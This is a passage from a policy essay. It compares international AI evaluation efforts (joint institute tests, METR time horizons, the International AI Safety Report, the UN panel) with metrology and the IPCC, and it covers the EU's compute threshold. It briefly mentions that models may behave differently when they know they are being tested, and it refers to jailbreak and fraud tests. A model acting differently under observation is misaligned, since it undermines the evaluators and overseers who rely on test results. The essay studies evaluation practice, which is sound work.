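In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members dropped "safety" from the network's name and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented this as a renewed focus on the science of measurement, with Britain as coordinator. The narrower purpose may help keep members in the network, since governments can agree on how to run a test without agreeing on how dangerous AI is.

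The members' motives still differ. Britain cites public trust in AI, while NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) states that CAISI takes part to promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence. China would probably find it hard to join on those terms, even if the members invited it.

### Joint tests after the pilot

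The pilot had also found that Llama did much better in English than in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. The second joint test, in February 2025, followed up by examining how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, according to the Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025) also used the test to compare AI graders with human ones.

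The third test, whose results the network released in July 2025, was the largest. It covered agents, which are AI systems that plan and use tools to carry out a task. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes the test's two halves. In the half that Singapore led, the institutes used about 1,500 tasks in nine languages to see whether two models would leak sensitive information or help with fraud. The models passed only about 40 per cent of the English tasks. In their best languages, one model passed about 57 per cent and the other about 35 per cent.

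Two other models graded this behaviour, and people who checked the grades disagreed with one model about 23 per cent of the time and with the other about 28 per cent. In most languages the AI graders were more lenient than the people. Errors of that size could hide a real difference between two models, or make two countries' results appear to differ only because they used different graders.

For the other half, on cyberattacks, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models on two public sets of hacking tasks. They started with the same set-up, ten attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and then each changed different settings. Raising the temperature, which makes output more random, worsened one model's results but hardly changed the other's. Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes. Newer models gain more from extra tokens, so the same limit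 could reduce their successes. Virtual machine faults occurred on 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks the two models failed, and may have lowered their scores.

This was good preparation for writing guidance, but the institutes divided the work instead of duplicating it, and duplication had been the most informative feature of the pilot. UK AISI's account reports results by model, not by institute. It also anonymizes the models, so outsiders can't repeat the tests. The United States isn't listed as a participant in the second or third test, though NIST credits CAISI with founding the network. These exercises therefore give little indication of how closely American and British testers would agree now.

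### What the members agreed in 2026

The network published eight areas of consensus in February 2026. Its members agree, for example, that evaluators should decide in advance what a test is for, describe it well enough for others to repeat it, state how uncertain the result is, and check for faults by reading transcripts. They also want headline findings that a policymaker can understand. NIST called the consensus "preliminary", a word that doesn't appear in the British account.

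The members left five questions open:

- whether a test needs a theory of how the ability it measures could cause harm
- what to prioritise on a small budget
- what information to share and what to keep secret
- how flexible report templates should be
- how to test a whole AI system, such as a model with its tools, as opposed to the model alone

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science issued more detailed guidance in July 2026, when its members met in Seoul. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* is for third-party evaluators who use existing tests with automatic grading.

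The document's guidance on comparability treats grading and prompting differently. Evaluators should apply the same scoring criteria and graders to every model. They may vary prompts and settings to find the best that each model can do, since a prompt that suits one model may hold another back. If the three institutes had followed this guidance in 2024, a common grading method would have removed one cause of the gap in the maths scores. The guidance would have allowed the nine-point gap in the reading scores, provided that each team documented its prompt.

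When eliciting a model's capabilities, evaluators should tune their prompts on one part of a test and report the score from another, because a prompt may just happen to fit the questions it was tuned on. The document suggests two to five questions for exploration, 70 to 80 per cent of the test for tuning, and 20 to 30 per cent for the final score.

This protection makes the score less precise. A quarter of a 200-question test is 50 questions. If a model gets half of them right, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 14 points either way, compared with 7 points on the full test. According to the document, its percentages are a rule of thumb, and a very large test needs a smaller share for tuning. But tests of dangerous abilities are often small. A quarter of the 11 tasks in AISI's self-replication series would be about three.

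Reports should state how much reasoning the evaluators allowed the model, which company hosted it and whether its safeguards were on. Evaluators should keep complete logs and the exact versions of the model and the test code. They should also report any model output that refers to being tested, because the model might behave differently in real use.

Most of the statistics behind official warnings fall outside the document's scope. It excludes tests of agents, attempts to break safeguards, and studies of how much a model helps people with a task. That leaves out METR's time horizon and AISI's cyber series, jailbreak tests and study of novices writing virus protocols. The document notes that many of its recommended practices would suit agents too, and UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) names agents as a priority for the next round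 of guidance.

The document imposes no obligations on members. It says what evaluators "should" do, and does not require one institute to accept another's results. It does mention a stricter rule in the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible.

Members may still converge on the same methods, and the larger institutes have the most influence over which ones. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science bases its guidance on a draft from America's NIST and cites Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot as examples of suitable software. Much of the common method therefore comes from the three countries that ran the pilot.

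### Disclosure with exceptions, and a vote among experts

In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), the country's AI safety institute argues that evaluators should disclose as much as they safely can. At a minimum, they should give the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limits of the result and any conflict of interest. In a hypothetical example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 74 to 89 per cent, so a rival that scores 87 may not be any better.

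The Canadian institute would let evaluators withhold techniques for getting past safeguards, as well as test questions that contain dangerous knowledge or could end up in training data. Evaluators would still explain how they built and checked a secret set of questions, and could show sensitive material to trusted governments or the developer. Canadian officials could then check a British result whose details the public can't see.

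These exceptions all concern the design of the test and don't include commercial sensitivity, which Anthropic gave as a reason for cutting METR's study. The Canadian principles therefore offer little support for removing a forecast or an estimate of research speed, though they don't require anyone to publish either.

Evals-Consensus, an initiative that began around the start of 2026, sought agreement well beyond governments. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions separately, see a summary of everyone's answers, and revise their own over several rounds. This gives the most senior person less sway over the others than in a meeting. The newsletter *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) reports that the organisers registered their procedure in advance and sought participants from policy, industry, universities and evaluation practice.

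The first guidance came out by June, after a public consultation. The AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) reports that the guidance covers how to construct, document, maintain, use and report evaluations, and that individuals and organisations around the world signed a statement supporting it. Governments could reasonably treat this support as a sign of what many practitioners think is sound. But experts who agree on good practice can still get different scores from the same model. Finding out whether they do requires comparing their results, as physical laboratories routinely do.

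### How laboratories learned to accept each other's measurements

A factory that buys a measuring instrument abroad needs to know whether it can trust the foreign calibration certificate, and its government faces the same problem when it enforces safety rules on imports. In October 1999 the national metrology institutes, the laboratories that maintain each country's measurement standards, began to sign an arrangement to recognise one another's work. Institutes from 38 countries and two international organisations signed that year, according to BIPM's *Revised CIPM MRA documents* (2021).

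The International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM, from its French name) wrote *Mutual recognition of national measurement standards and of calibration and measurement certificates* (1999), which describes the agreement as a technical arrangement among laboratory directors and "not a diplomatic treaty". The arrangement creates no binding rights or obligations in national or international law, and an institute can leave with six months' notice. On Abbott and Snidal's three scales, it is very low in obligation and high in precision. It also involves a fair amount of delegation, because disagreements go first to technical or regional committees and then, if necessary, to CIPM.

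The evidence comes mainly from key comparisons. Several institutes measure the same object, or closely matched objects, with their own equipment. They send in their values and uncertainties before they see anyone else's. The organisers derive a reference value and calculate each institute's degree of equivalence from its deviation:

d_i = x_i − x_ref

Here x_i is the value from institute i and x_ref is the reference value. The organisers also calculate the uncertainty of each deviation. To compare two institutes, they subtract one deviation from the other. CIPM calls the reference value a close approximation to the value in international units, though not necessarily the best one. The institutes can therefore learn how far apart their results are without first deciding which is right.

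Even the kilogram still needs comparisons between laboratories, because they get slightly different results when they put its fixed definition into practice. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), which coordinates the work, reports that a recent key comparison had ten participants and 18 travelling standards. The comparison produced the third consensus value for the kilogram, for use from 1 March 2026.

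Each institute also declares which quantities it can measure, over what range and with what uncertainty. BIPM's *Overview and implementation of the CIPM MRA* (2023) describes how these claims are reviewed. Specialists from the institute's own region examine a claim first, followed by specialists from other regions, and BIPM publishes it once they all approve. The main evidence is the institute's record in comparisons. The institute must also have a quality management system that meets an international standard, and its regional organisation must arrange a full review at least every five years.

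The rules use "shall" for these requirements, although the arrangement has no legal force. An institute that falls short can't get its claim into the public database. The institutes all want their claims listed there and in effect control access to it, so they can enforce standards without a court.

In mid-November 2026, the database listed 262 participants, 1,290 key comparisons, 786 supplementary comparisons for more specific needs, and 26,448 capability claims, according to BIPM's *Calibration and Measurement Capabilities*. CIPM (2016) called the arrangement a great success but acknowledged that the comparisons, reviews and database required significant resources. After 15 years, several laboratory directors had asked for a review to make it more efficient.

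### Where the analogy holds

AI evaluators have no unit of ability that corresponds to the kilogram, as METR's minutes illustrate, but metrology institutes also compare measurements that are defined by a procedure. To measure Rockwell hardness, for instance, a technician presses a diamond cone into metal with a set force and records how deep it goes. A score on a fixed AI test under fixed conditions is similarly defined by its procedure. Institutes could learn to agree closely on such scores, even if the scores turned out to be a poor guide to what a model does outside the test.

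Open models are in some ways better objects to circulate than metal weights. Every institute can download an identical copy, which doesn't wear out or gather dust on the way. The copies can still perform differently when run. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that hosting companies sometimes compress a model or configure it badly, and recommends checking early results against published ones.

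A closed model is harder to circulate because institutes usually access it through the developer, which could change it between one institute's test and the next. Institutes could compare their methods on an open model, but open models trail the best closed ones, so the comparison would check those methods on somewhat weaker models than the ones that worry ministers most.

The tests also become less useful over time, even if the models don't degrade. The network acknowledged that GSM8K and SQuAD2.0 were probably saturated before the pilot began. A long series of comparisons would regularly need new questions, with some overlap between old and new tests to keep results comparable.

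The biggest difference is that the AI network has no treaty comparable to the Metre Convention. States signed that convention in 1875, and it gave CIPM the authority to write the 1999 arrangement. Institutes from all 64 member states, including China, have now signed the arrangement. Metrology is therefore good evidence that laboratories can recognise each other's results without a binding duty to do so, but weaker evidence that they could have built the whole system without any binding agreement.

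Governments also have different interests in AI than in metrology. Countries benefit from using the same kilogram because parts and goods cross borders. In AI, a government may want a score that makes its own companies look good, as the American commerce secretary's use of CAISI's DeepSeek results suggests. That would make an outside check more valuable, but also harder to get everyone to accept.

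### What the AI network could copy now

The network could repeat its 2024 pilot regularly, with a current open model and tasks for agents. Each institute would submit its score before seeing the others', and the network would publish each institute's deviation from the average under its name. In the pilot, the average reading score was 77.8, so the published deviations would have been −0.3 points for Singapore, −4.5 for Britain and +4.9 for the United States.

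However, an average is a poor reference value for this purpose. Measurements of a weight can be too high or too low, but weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. Unless the model cheated or the testers fitted their prompt to the questions, the highest score is the best evidence of what the model can do. Compared with the American result, Singapore's prompt missed 5.2 points of ability and Britain's missed 9.4. If each institute used its normal methods, several rounds of such comparisons would show ministers how much their institute tends to miss. They would also give the institutes a more realistic margin of error than the ±0.4 reported with the British score.

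AI institutes could also make capability claims, as metrology institutes do. AISI might declare that it can measure success on cyber tasks up to a certain length, with a stated uncertainty, and institutes in other regions would review its evidence. The Canadian rules on disclosure would let reviewers see secret tasks that stay out of the public database. A country with a small institute could then decide whose figures to rely on without repeating every test.

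AI testing would need a faster timetable than the metrologists'. The kilogram comparison is dated 2024, and its consensus value came into use in March 2026. AISI's cyber time horizon would double about five times in two years at the rate the institute estimated in February 2026. A faster schedule seems feasible, since the three institutes tested Llama and traced the error in the maths scores between October and November 2024.

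The institutes wouldn't need to wait for China to join the network. A Chinese laboratory could download the same open model, run the same public tasks and publish its own deviation from the reference value.

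## Expert reports, from the climate panel to the International AI Safety Report

In March 1958 Charles David Keeling, a chemist at the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California, began measuring carbon dioxide in the air on Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii. By 1965 the US president's science advisers were citing his findings and projecting future levels of the gas, 27 years before governments agreed a climate treaty.

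Almost nobody now disputes Keeling's Mauna Loa figures. It is harder to say what they mean for the climate, and governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) to do so in words they all approve. AI has expert reports too, but governments don't approve their wording, and the figures in them are far less settled than Keeling's.

### The Mauna Loa record

Earlier chemists' measurements of carbon dioxide in the air had varied erratically. Keeling used a more accurate method and found almost the same value, about 310 parts per million, wherever he sampled air far from cities and forests. Harry Wexler of the US Weather Bureau wanted continuous measurements, while Roger Revelle of Scripps preferred a large survey every decade or so. Keeling, working from Scripps, made the continuous measurements and within a few years found a seasonal cycle and a steady rise. The Scripps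 CO2 Program's *Keeling Curve Lessons* argues that with only one survey a decade, people could reasonably have asked whether the rise was a random fluctuation.

The scientists also chose to report carbon dioxide as a share of the molecules in dry air, because humidity would otherwise distort the results. Tans and Thoning (2008), who worked on the US government's measurements, give an example in *How CO2 is Measured*. If dry air contains 413 parts per million of carbon dioxide, adding water vapour until it makes up 3 per cent of the air lowers the figure to 400.6, although the amount of carbon dioxide hasn't changed. Similarly, a model's score can change when evaluators give it better tools, although the model is the same. Evaluators can't remove this effect the way scientists remove water vapour, so they can only keep the tools constant or report what they changed.

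NOAA, the US government's ocean and atmosphere agency, checks its instrument constantly. Once an hour the instrument switches from outside air to a reference gas, and staff work with the difference between the two readings, Δ. About every two weeks they also run five standard gases of known composition, and fit a curve that converts Δ into x, the amount of carbon dioxide:

x = c₀ + c₁ · Δ + c₂ · Δ²

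They then test the curve by running two more cylinders of known gas as if the contents were unknown, alternating every 11 hours. A wrong reading reveals a fault in the calibration. Because the test falls at a different time each day, it can also reveal faults that occur only at certain hours. AI evaluators could use an old open model in the same way, rerunning it whenever they change their tasks, software or graders.

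Even so, Keeling's group made a large error. They had mixed their reference gases from carbon dioxide and nitrogen, and in the early 1970s they discovered that their analysers responded differently to carbon dioxide in ordinary air, which contains oxygen. Sundquist and Ralph Keeling (Charles David's son) recount in *The Mauna Loa Carbon Dioxide Record* (2009) that the group had to raise the whole record by 2.5 to 4 parts per million. Earlier conclusions still held because most depended on changes over time, not on the absolute level. METR's defenders make the same argument for its doubling time. But Keeling's group could measure their error by experiment, which METR can't do while most of its longest tasks lack human completion times.

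NOAA has taken its own measurements at Mauna Loa since May 1974, alongside those of Scripps. The two programmes use different calibration scales, analysers and rules for selecting data. Tans and Thoning report that their monthly averages differed by 0.07 parts per million on average between 1974 and 2019. Staff also compare the data with results from 15 other laboratories, according to Air & Space Magazine's *The Enduring Climate Legacy of Mauna Loa*.

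Tans and Thoning put the accuracy of the carbon dioxide measurements at better than 0.2 parts per million. The level has risen by about 100 parts per million since Keeling's first samples, which is about 500 times the likely error. By contrast, the top of METR's original confidence interval for GPT-5's time horizon was about four times the bottom. At the seven-month doubling time METR first estimated, a fourfold increase would take 14 months.

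Anyone can download NOAA's hourly data and select from it differently, because NOAA keeps the hours it excludes in the file, with a code that gives the reason. It doesn't count air that has passed over the island's plants as background air, for example, because that air contains less carbon dioxide. In 2014 only 38 per cent of hours qualified. The Scripps CO2 Program also publishes its corrections. Its *Atmospheric CO2 Data* reports that one change to the calibration scale lowered recent readings from the program's main Mauna Loa instrument by 0.08 parts per million and raised those from flasks of air by 0.24.

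The record could easily have ended early. Budget cuts shut down the Scripps programme for part of 1964, and in the 1970s and 1980s federal officials tried to transfer all carbon dioxide monitoring to NOAA. Keeling replied that NOAA's programme might run into problems too, and that the measurements were important enough to justify two parallel sets at one site. A government that funded only one official measurement of AI time horizons would lose the check that a second set provides.

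With 19 years of data, Keeling called the rise in carbon dioxide "unquestionable" in *The Influence of Mauna Loa Observatory*. He treated the danger it posed as a separate question that was still open.

### Line-by-line approval at the climate panel

The IPCC deals with questions of that second kind. It assesses published research rather than taking its own measurements, and its member governments decide whether to endorse the result. It completed its first assessment in 1990, and governments adopted the UN climate convention in 1992, so they had endorsed an account of the science before they took on any climate treaty obligations. Governments could therefore agree on the evidence without a treaty, though this sequence doesn't prove that the assessment produced the treaty.

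In the IPCC's vocabulary, "acceptance" is the lightest of three endorsements, which the IPCC (2013) defines in its procedures.

| Term | What governments do | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Agree that the text is comprehensive, objective and balanced, without discussing each line | Full reports |
| Adoption | Endorse the text section by section | The longer part of a synthesis report |
| Approval | Discuss and agree every line | Summaries for policymakers |

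Experts review the first draft of a report, and then governments and experts review the second. Governments also send written comments on the final draft of the summary before their delegates meet to approve it.

The approved summary must be consistent with the facts in the full report. To ensure this, the delegates should consult the coordinating lead authors, the scientists in charge of each chapter. The authors have no formal veto, but the consistency requirement gives them grounds to refuse when a delegate wants a sentence that contradicts a chapter. They have less protection against cuts, because a summary can leave out an important finding and still be consistent with the chapters.

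Delegates can't rewrite the chapters, which remain the lead authors' responsibility. But once governments have accepted the chapters, the authors may make substantive changes only to match the summary, so wording that governments negotiated can enter the scientists' text. According to an IPCC fact sheet (2024), the authors identify these changes in writing.

The IPCC also standardises how authors express uncertainty. They rate their confidence in a finding from very low to very high, based on the strength of the evidence and how far experts agree. Likelihood terms stand for probabilities, with "likely" meaning at least 66 per cent, "very likely" at least 90 and "virtually certain" at least 99. If the authors judge well, up to one in ten statements they call "very likely" should turn out false.

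These terms let readers follow a finding over decades. In 1995 governments approved a statement that the evidence suggested a discernible human influence on the climate. In 2001 they agreed that greenhouse gases had "likely" caused most of the recent warming, and in 2007 they raised this to "very likely". In 2021 they approved the word "unequivocal" for human influence on warming. An AI assessor using the same scale might have high confidence that time horizons grew in 2025, medium confidence in the rate, and low confidence that the rate applied to ordinary office work.

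Approval takes a lot of work. According to EAERE, an association of environmental economists that sent observers, delegates from about 200 governments went through a summary of about 40 pages in 2021. The summary condensed some 3,000 pages that about 200 authors had spent three years writing. The following February, delegates spent two weeks on another 35 pages. Bomzan (2022), writing for the Third World Network, describes long disputes over "losses and damages" from climate change and over proposals to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight.

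Governments also use these sessions to protect their interests. According to EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*, large emitters and fossil fuel producers, including the United States, China and Saudi Arabia, weakened the message of a later summary. In *The Politics of Approval*, Hughes (2024) studies the tactics of authors and delegates and finds that participation in writing and approving the summaries is unequal.

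### Who stands behind the International AI Safety Report

The governments at Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit wanted a shared evidence base for AI as well, which led to the International AI Safety Report. Britain commissioned it, AISI provides part of the secretariat, and Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in February.

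Bengio and his team of more than 30 writers had full discretion over the content. Outside specialists reviewed early drafts. The team then sent a consolidated draft to senior researchers, civil society groups, companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and an Expert Advisory Panel nominated by governments and international organisations. The panel gave technical feedback, which the writers used where they thought it appropriate. No government approved the text, and a disclaimer says it does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it.

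Twenty-nine countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominated panel members for the 2026 edition. The countries include Britain, China, France, Germany, India, Japan and Saudi Arabia, but not the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies. In October 2025 the panel still had representatives from 30 countries. Bengio confirmed in February that the United States, which had backed the first edition, had commented on drafts of the second but declined to back the final version. It is unclear whether American officials objected to the content or were withdrawing from international projects in general. The United States had also left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January.

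China's support is valuable because China doesn't belong to the network of government AI institutes. But most of the 29 countries backed the report only by nominating a reviewer. This is a weaker commitment than even the IPCC's "acceptance", in which governments vouch that a report is comprehensive, objective and balanced.

Some ministers have gone further, including Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, who called the report "a strong scientific evidence-base" for decisions (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026). Britain also has the greatest conflict of interest, because AISI helps to run the secretariat and has a stake in how the writers treat its research. The main protection against this is the writers' control over the content.

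### The time horizon in successive reports

The first edition came out in January 2025, two months before Kwa and colleagues introduced the time horizon. Bengio soon concluded that AI was moving too fast for a yearly publication and began issuing shorter updates. The first was *International AI Safety Report 2025: First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). *International AI Safety Report 2025: Second Key Update* followed in November and covered safeguards and risk management (Bengio, 2025, foreword).

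| Publication | What the writers claimed | How they hedged it |
|---|---|---|
| First Key Update, October 2025 | The 50% time horizon rose from 18 minutes to over two hours in a year | Agents work largely in controlled environments; evidence from other fields is preliminary and less robust |
| Second edition, February 2026 | The 80% time horizon rose from under 10 minutes to about half an hour in a year, and has doubled roughly every seven months for six years | 80% is probably too unreliable for many professional uses; the tasks lack the mess of real projects; the trend may not continue |

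The claims imply different rates of progress. If "over two hours" means METR's original estimate of 137 minutes for GPT-5, the October figures show growth of 7.6 times in a year, or a doubling about every four months. Growth from 10 minutes to 30 is a doubling every seven and a half months. The difference comes mainly from the switch from one success rate to the other, but someone who read both publications might conclude that progress had slowed over the winter.

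The October figures are also weak evidence of a four-month doubling time, because they use only one model at each end of the period. If GPT-5's true horizon was at the bottom of METR's confidence interval, the doubling time was more than six months.

Bengio and colleagues projected that if the length of tasks AI systems can complete kept doubling every seven months, it would reach several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030. In August 2025, GPT-5 could complete tasks that take people 25 minutes with an 80 per cent success rate. With a doubling every seven months from there, the best models would reach about 79 hours, or two working weeks, by January 2030. AISI later calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's data on recent models, which would bring the best models to more than a year of work by the same date. Neither extrapolation is very reliable over such a long period, but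 officials planning for 2030 should know how much they differ.

METR published its January revision only days before the second edition appeared, which left Bengio and colleagues little chance to update the report. The second edition gives the best 50 per cent horizon as "just over two hours" in one passage and as 2.5 hours in another, both well below METR's new value.

The press release obscured the hedges. The Office of the Chair announced that AI could complete some software tasks that would take a programmer "multiple hours", but gave no success rate. Bengio and colleagues said in their list of key developments that AI agents could "reliably complete" some tasks of about half an hour. Both statements are defensible, but ministers' speeches would probably use the first.

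### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The UN Innovation Network's *The Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* describes its mandate as strictly scientific and non-political. The panel assesses evidence that governments can use but has no power to regulate. Its 40 experts come from every region and serve in a personal capacity, according to UN News (2026).

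The secretary-general proposed the panel's members, and in February 2026 the General Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to two, with only the United States and Paraguay against. Governments thus voted on who would write the reports, but not on their content. An American representative objected that the panel went beyond the UN's role. That objection is about who should measure AI, and would apply whatever the panel found.

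The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) came out on 1 July, days before governments met in Geneva for a new Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The UN invited all 193 member states to the dialogue (Brookings, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

When the United Nations (2026) announced the preliminary report, it highlighted the panel's warning that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. This warning and the similar claim that AISI's directors made in November are expert judgements, not statistics.

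Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, with the journalist Maria Ressa. He and his colleagues narrowed the 2026 International AI Safety Report to risks at the frontier of AI, partly to complement the panel's work. Coordinating the two avoids duplication and fits Haas's account of how one network of experts can bring several governments to the same view. But if both bodies report the same trend, a sceptic can point out that they share a chair and probably many of their sources.

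### Rating AI by expert judgement

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, measures AI in another way. It published its AI Capability Indicators in June 2025, after working on them with more than 50 experts. They consist of nine scales:

- language
- social interaction
- problem solving
- creativity
- metacognition and critical thinking
- knowledge, learning and memory
- vision
- physical manipulation of objects
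- robotic intelligence

Each scale has five levels, and the fifth corresponds to full human ability. In the first ratings, the experts placed the best systems at level 2 or 3 on every scale.

The experts use their own judgment to decide which level the test results support. This lets them cover abilities such as social interaction, for which METR has no comparable series. It also protects the scales from saturation, because the experts can switch to a harder test and keep the same level descriptions, whereas METR has to build new tasks and recalculate its series.

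The levels are less precise than METR's time horizons. They only rank abilities, and the step from 2 to 3 may not be as large as the step from 3 to 4, so nobody can calculate a doubling time from them. The best models' time horizon could grow several times over while their rating stayed at level 3, and the rating could then jump to 4 after a fairly small improvement. METR's measurements in minutes at least lead to a testable prediction of how long the tasks will be that next year's models can complete.

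The ratings are also harder to check than METR's trend, because an outsider who doubts a level 3 rating can only ask other experts. The OECD could have two panels rate the same systems separately, then publish how often they disagreed, much as the AI institutes compared human graders with automatic ones.

The OECD also contributed four scenarios for 2030 to the second International AI Safety Report, and its analysts consider all four plausible. Progress could stall, slow down, continue at its recent pace or accelerate. If it stalls, AI systems in 2030 can do tasks that take people hours, but unreliably. If it continues at its recent pace, they can do many professional tasks that take people a month. In November 2026, METR reported that recent models had completed some tasks that take people about a working week. Models had therefore passed the lowest scenario's task length on well-specified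 software work within nine months of the report's publication, though they may still prove as unreliable as that scenario projects.

In a pilot survey that Bengio and colleagues cite, AI forecasting experts gave a median 20 per cent chance that six years of progress would be compressed into two in the next few years, a threefold speed-up. Skilled general forecasters gave 8 per cent. METR later considered a speed-up of up to threefold possible for Anthropic alone.

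### Whether governments should approve AI reports

| Body | Governments' part in choosing the experts | Governments' part in the wording |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Nominate possible authors | Approve the summary line by line |
| International AI Safety Report | Nominate members of an advisory panel | None; panel members may comment |
| UN scientific panel | Appoint all 40 members | None; the panel writes independently |

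Approval is valuable because some of the governments giving it would prefer a different answer. Oil exporters and the largest emitters have agreed to every line of the IPCC's summaries, so their negotiators can't easily dismiss those lines as the opinion of foreign scientists. The weakening that critics complain about also adds some credibility, since a finding that remains after a week of objections from Saudi Arabia is unlikely to be exaggerated. If the United States and China approved even a cautious sentence on how fast AI is improving, treaty negotiators could start from it. They can't start from the International AI Safety Report in the same way, because any government may praise it one year and abandon it the next, as the United States did.

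The usual objection is that the process is too slow, and most of the delay comes from writing and review rather than the approval meeting. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it grows by about 8 per cent during a two-week meeting. Under IPCC rules, experts normally get at least six weeks to review the first draft, governments and experts at least eight weeks for the second, and governments at least eight more for the summary. Over those 22 weeks, the horizon would grow 2.4-fold, and writing the report takes another three years. An AI panel would have to shorten the review periods, as the IPCC is allowed to do.

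An AI report can also go out of date even if governments don't have to approve it, as the second edition's time horizons did, because a careful review takes months. Short updates like the one in October 2025 help more than removing governments from the process would, though governments would probably be reluctant to meet several times a year to approve them.

Dilution is the more serious problem for AI statistics. IPCC delegates work by consensus, so a few determined governments can hold up a sentence. If one delegation wanted a doubling time of four months and another wanted seven, they might settle on a statement that capabilities are "improving rapidly", which would be true but too vague to use for planning. The authors couldn't use the consistency rule to object, because the vaguer wording would still be consistent with their chapters.

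The events of February 2026 are the best argument for leaving the text to experts. If governments had had to approve the text by consensus, the United States could have blocked findings or stayed away, and without it the governments' approval would have meant much less. Instead, Bengio's team kept its figures and hedges and published on time, with China still on the advisory panel. A government loses little by rejecting such a report, but it can't stop others from using it.

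Governments could also approve a method and leave the number to experts. The IPCC does something close to this for greenhouse gas inventories, where governments endorse guidelines and each country calculates its own emissions. For AI, governments could agree line by line on a definition of the time horizon, a required success rate, the error bars and the warnings that must accompany any estimate. An expert body could then publish the latest values every few months without another round of approval. Delegates would still argue over whether to require a 50 or 80 per cent success rate, since the choice affects how fast AI seems to be improving, but they would have to settle the question before they knew the results for the next models.

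## The European computing threshold, a figure written into binding law

The European Union worked in the opposite order, setting the number first. When its lawmakers agreed the AI Act in December 2023, they settled on a threshold of 10^25 arithmetic operations used to train a model. In July 2025, the European Commission published guidelines on how to count those operations. Unlike METR's time horizon, the EU's threshold imposes legal duties. A company whose model passes it must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

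### Counting operations instead of abilities

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A floating-point operation is a single calculation, such as a multiplication, with numbers that may have decimal places. Ten million billion billion of them make 10^25. FLOPS with a capital S usually means operations per second, a speed, and people often confuse the two.

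AISI and METR measure what a model can do. Lawmakers can use compute, an input to training, as a proxy for capability because models trained with more compute have usually been more capable. The underlying pattern is called a scaling law. When developers increase a model's size and training data together, its prediction errors fall along a fairly smooth curve.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), lists the practical advantages of a compute threshold. A developer can estimate compute before training a model, when there is nothing yet to test. Outsiders can in principle check the estimate without seeing trade secrets. Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold mostly affects rich companies. A further advantage is that weak elicitation, which can lower a test score, doesn't lower the compute count.

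### The presumption and how to rebut it

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, classifies a general-purpose model as posing "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them unless the provider (the company that puts the model on the EU market) shows otherwise. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Annex XIII lists the criteria, including benchmark results and the number of users.

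A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model passing the threshold or of learning that it will. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission asks providers to estimate training compute before the main training run, since they have to reserve the computing power in advance anyway. The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, although they don't bind companies and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority.

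A provider that thinks the presumption is wrong for its model can argue this when it notifies the Commission. It might send benchmark results, or forecasts of them if the model isn't finished. The Commission will not exempt a model because of its safeguards, since the risks they address are still there. The provider must meet all the duties while it waits for a decision. A provider that wins an exemption must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

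The threshold is fixed at 10^25 FLOP, but the Commission compares a model with the most advanced models at the time of notification, rather than with a fixed level of ability. A company that trains a model just above the threshold therefore has a better case for exemption each year, even if the model could do as much harm as one that failed to get an exemption earlier.

Article 51 also requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. It would do so by delegated act, without renegotiating the AI Act. A delegated act is a form of secondary law that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments object, normally within three months.

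### Estimating the compute of one model

For many language models, the Commission accepts a simple approximation:

C ≈ 6 · P · D

C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, with about two when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training program works out how to correct it.

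A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens gives

C ≈ 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP,

which is 3.6 times the threshold. The model would have crossed it after about 4.2 trillion tokens. Meta's Llama 3 405B is about this size, and *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* reports that the Austrian regulator RTR puts its compute at about 3.8 × 10^25. The approximation works only for dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. Many recent models use only a fraction of them at a time, so a calculation with the full number would come out too high.

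A company can also start from its hardware:

C = N · L · H · U

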